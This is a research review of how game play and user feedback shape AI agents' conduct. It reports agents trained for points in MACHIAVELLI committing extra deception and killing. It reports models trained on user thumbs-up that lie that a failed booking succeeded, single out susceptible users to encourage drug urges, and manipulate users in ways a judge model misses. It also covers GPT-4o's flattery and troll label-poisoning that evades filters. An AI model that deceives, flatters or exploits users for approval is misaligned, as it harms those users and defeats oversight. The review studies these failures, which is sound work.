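Acting in a virtual world lies somewhere between imagining a choice and making it. In a second experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people increasing detail about the imagined situation, and their answers moved closer to what people did for real. A good simulator can supply that detail, but it usually can't supply a real gain for the player or a real injury to somebody else.

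Virtual reality also changes people's answers to moral dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man into its path. In *Virtual Morality* (2016), Francis, Howard and colleagues presented this dilemma to people either in a headset or on a questionnaire. In the first of their two studies, 70% pushed the man in virtual reality, while 20% endorsed pushing him on the questionnaire. Other studies in Pucci and Gagliardi's review found smaller gaps, such as 54% against 41%. Researchers can't run the experiment in real life, so it is unclear which answer is closer to what people would do.

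Other research suggests that games distort moral choices less than this. According to *Design Bioethics*, most players in several studies said they chose in games as they would in life, and questionnaires about their moral values predicted their choices. *It's Double Edged*, a paper on adolescents and video games, cites a study of the role-playing game *Fallout 3* with a similar result. In the *Mass Effect* games, however, only one of the moral concerns that the questionnaire measured, care for others, predicted players' decisions.

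These findings support using story games to learn about people's moral outlook. They are weaker evidence about conduct, because people had no more at stake in the questionnaires than in the games, and the survey by FeldmanHall and colleagues shows how poorly people can predict behaviour when real money is involved.

### Games that reward harm

An agent can also learn harmful conduct from a game without watching anyone play. The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark by Pan and colleagues tests for this with 134 text-based games containing more than 572,000 scenes. Annotators labelled the choices in each scene for harms such as deception, stealing and killing, and for gains in money, influence and other kinds of power.

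Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train agents on ten of the games, with the games' own points as reward. They compared these agents with several alternatives:

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12% | 100 |
| Trained for points | 30% | 162 |
| Trained for points with an "artificial conscience" | 28% | 106 |
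| Trained for points, then half controlled by a harm classifier | 16% | 100 |
| Fully controlled by a harm classifier | 12% | 95 |

The artificial conscience is a network that predicts how harmful each action would be. During training, the program subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of any action whose predicted harm exceeds a threshold. This removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations and lowered the agent's score by only 7%. Most of the harm was therefore unnecessary for winning, and the agent had done it because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

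Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent as it is and changes how it picks actions:

P(action) = (1 − α) × P(agent picks it) + α × P(classifier picks it)

Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9, and the classifier, which favours harmless actions, gives that action a probability of 0.1. With α = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5. The method needs no retraining, but at that setting the agents lost nearly half their points, far more than they lost with the conscience.

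Each version of the classifier targeted a single kind of harm, and the table gives averages. Targeting one harm sometimes increased another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games. When the researchers reversed the method on agents trained with the conscience, deception and killing returned close to their original levels, so whether the method reduces harm depends on the intentions of whoever controls it.

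The benchmark also suggests how to deal with conduct that is acceptable only inside a game. The annotators read the scenes and judged them with nothing to win, so their labels supplied a standard that the points did not. Researchers could ask people to label recorded play in the same way, marking which acts would be wrong in real life. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested language models, but they used Llama 2 7B, which is too old to indicate how today's agents would behave.

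### Choices that rarely come up

People show some of their most important values only in rare situations, such as when a friend is in danger or a promise has become hard to keep. If a player faced such a choice once in 1,000 hours, DeepMind's Playroom recordings, which cover just over a year of play, would contain roughly nine examples. The sessions were also far too short to show someone keeping a promise for a month.

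No study seems to have counted grave choices in ordinary play, but there is indirect evidence that they are scarce. MACHIAVELLI's games are full of crime and battle, yet Mujtaba and colleagues report that annotators labelled nearly 100 choices as killing and left almost 20,000 without that label. Because of this imbalance, they sampled equal numbers of examples with and without each kind of harm to train their classifiers.

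Balancing the training data doesn't remove the difficulty, because harmful choices are still rare when the agent plays. Across all kinds of harm, the classifiers were right about 89% of the time and caught about 90% of the harmful choices. If the killing classifier matched these averages, it would catch 90 killings out of 100 but also raise about 2,200 false alarms, so only around 4% of its warnings would be correct.

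Players may also avoid slow or dull subjects. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, compared what people typed in LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game, with what paid crowdworkers had written for the same fictional world. The players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers and "hug" 3.7 times as often, but "week" and "year" about half as often. They also wrote less about harvests, villagers and work. The researchers conclude that players want exciting, emotional conversations. An agent that learned from these players would see many examples of affection and aggression but few of patience.

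Feedback has a similar bias towards the short term. DeepMind's raters, for example, marked moments of progress within five-minute episodes.

Researchers can stage the choices that ordinary play leaves out, as Cannell's proposed final test would. Virtual reality lets them do this for situations that would be unethical to create in real life, which Pucci and Gagliardi count among its main advantages. In one driving study with 189 participants, 70% were willing to sacrifice themselves when five to seven pedestrians were in danger, and participants saved children more often than they saved adults. Another study, with only 15 participants, observed no self-sacrifice.

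Staged choices give researchers enough examples to compare, but the lack of real consequences matters most in these cases. A driver who swerves into a virtual wall loses nothing. The participants who imagined the electric shocks were also generous when they had nothing to lose, so 70% probably overestimates the share of people who would give up their lives.

Long-term conduct is easier to find, because some virtual worlds have lasted for years. Pardus players made friends, betrayed them and forgave them over more than three years. Researchers could teach agents loyalty or forgiveness by training them on the histories of long-lasting communities, if the members agreed.

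### Who plays

A game's players are the people who heard about it, could afford it and enjoyed it. EVE Online charges about $15 a month, and Belaza and colleagues found that rich countries tend to have more players per head than poor ones. Among players, a few may provide most of the teaching, as a handful of dedicated trainers did for Cobot. Someone who dislikes how an agent behaves may just leave, and then the agent learns nothing from them.

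LIGHT shows what researchers can gain by relying on volunteers. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019) introduced its game world, for which crowdworkers had written 663 locations and 1,755 characters. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, later opened a version to the public. Each player received a character and a setting, and exchanged six messages with a model playing another character. An automatic "dungeon master" gave the player stars for staying in character, and a leaderboard showed the totals.

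The models learned by a kind of behavioural cloning, in which whatever the player typed next counted as the correct reply and what the model had said was ignored. After each round, the researchers retrained the models and put them back in the game. When the models had to pick a player's real reply from 20 options, their accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then to 87.6%.

By the end of the study's data collection, 13,188 people had played and supplied 41,131 conversations for training. The researchers paid directly only for advertising, so each message cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker. The players' messages were also more useful for predicting other players, so the researchers could match the accuracy they got from all the crowdworkers' data for about an eighth of the cost.

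These models learned to talk like people playing knights and thieves. Shuster and colleagues point out that "I'm going to steal your money" is far less offensive from a thief in a game than from a digital assistant. An agent trained on such conversations and then used outside the game would have to know that the thief's threats were part of the role.

The stars did not measure good conduct either, because the dungeon master scored each reply by the probability a model assigned to it in context. A player whose character unexpectedly forgave an enemy might have earned fewer stars than one whose character drew a sword.

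### Hostile players

Some people try to spoil an agent's training. Meta researchers examined messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. The paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, also tests ways of protecting a model from such users.

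In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small network to recognise unsafe messages using labels from simulated users. When every user was honest, the network misclassified 4% of new messages. The researchers then turned half of the users into trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls sent only unsafe messages, worded to make the danger hard to spot, and labelled them all safe.

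| Protection | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels one by one | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 12% | 28% |
| Remove the trolls' data using the correct answers | 8% | 5% |

Looking at users as well as single labels helps because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. One of the methods combines both kinds of evidence:

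score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust is the probability that a network trained on other data gives to the user's label. Suppose that two users each supply a label with a trust of 0.6, and that α is 0.5. If the first user's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, the label scores 0.75. If the second user's average is 0.2, the label scores 0.40, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 would discard it. On the BlenderBot messages, too, this method was better at finding poor contributions than judging each message alone.

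None of the filters did better than ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. The filters had to learn to spot suspicious labels from the same corrupted data, which contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages. A patient group of trolls could therefore do more damage than crude vandals.

Filtering is also harder when the subject is values. Ju and colleagues knew the correct label for every message, but people may disagree about whether it is fair to attack a weaker player. In that case, a filter that removes anyone who often contradicts the model will remove people with sincere minority views along with the trolls. Telling them apart probably requires the judgment of other people. Wikipedia's editors, whom Ju and colleagues mention, deal with vandals directly, and LambdaMOO's residents eventually voted on such matters. Researchers can also recruit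 people whom the game didn't attract, though they then lose some of the savings that made volunteers appealing.

### When people approve of what harms them

Even honest players may reward an agent for things that are bad for them. In LIGHT, the researchers also judged models by how often players went on to another conversation. A larger model contradicted itself less and stayed on topic better than a smaller one, but its players continued about three percentage points less often. Crowdworkers called its messages repetitive or boring more than twice as often as the smaller model's. Boredom is a fair reason to leave a game, but this measure would also lower the score of an agent that told players something useful but unwelcome.

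OpenAI encountered a more serious case in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

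Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery at that stage. It released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

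OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, and it also suspected changes to memory and training data. The case is therefore stronger evidence that user approval failed to reveal the problem than that it caused the problem. OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each release and let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of approval by using simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They took language models already trained to be safe, mainly Llama 3 8B, and trained them repeatedly on a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user but received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the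 booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made a small share of users easy to influence, and those users approved when the chatbot encouraged their urges. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

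A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose ordinary users give good advice an average approval of 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users give good advice 0.2 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

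Reinforcement learning moves towards targeting susceptible users because this gets the most reward. The average rises by only 0.014, so a company that looked at averages would see a slight improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the change in the 2% experiment.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose how they would respond. Their experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many real people are susceptible. An agent in a virtual world might identify such people more easily than a chatbot, because it would play with the same people for months. A separate learner for each person, like Cobot's, would let the agent respect that person's tastes but also learn their weaknesses.

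One remedy is to have someone other than the user judge the agent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge model was less able to recognise this as manipulation. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests.

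Paid raters who never talk to the agent are harder to manipulate, because the agent has no information about them individually and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Waiting to ask users until they have seen the consequences also helps, as it did with the shopping chatbots. A user would discover the booking lie at the airport. But harmful advice might take years to show its effects, and a user whom the agent had talked into a bad habit might still be grateful for the encouragement.
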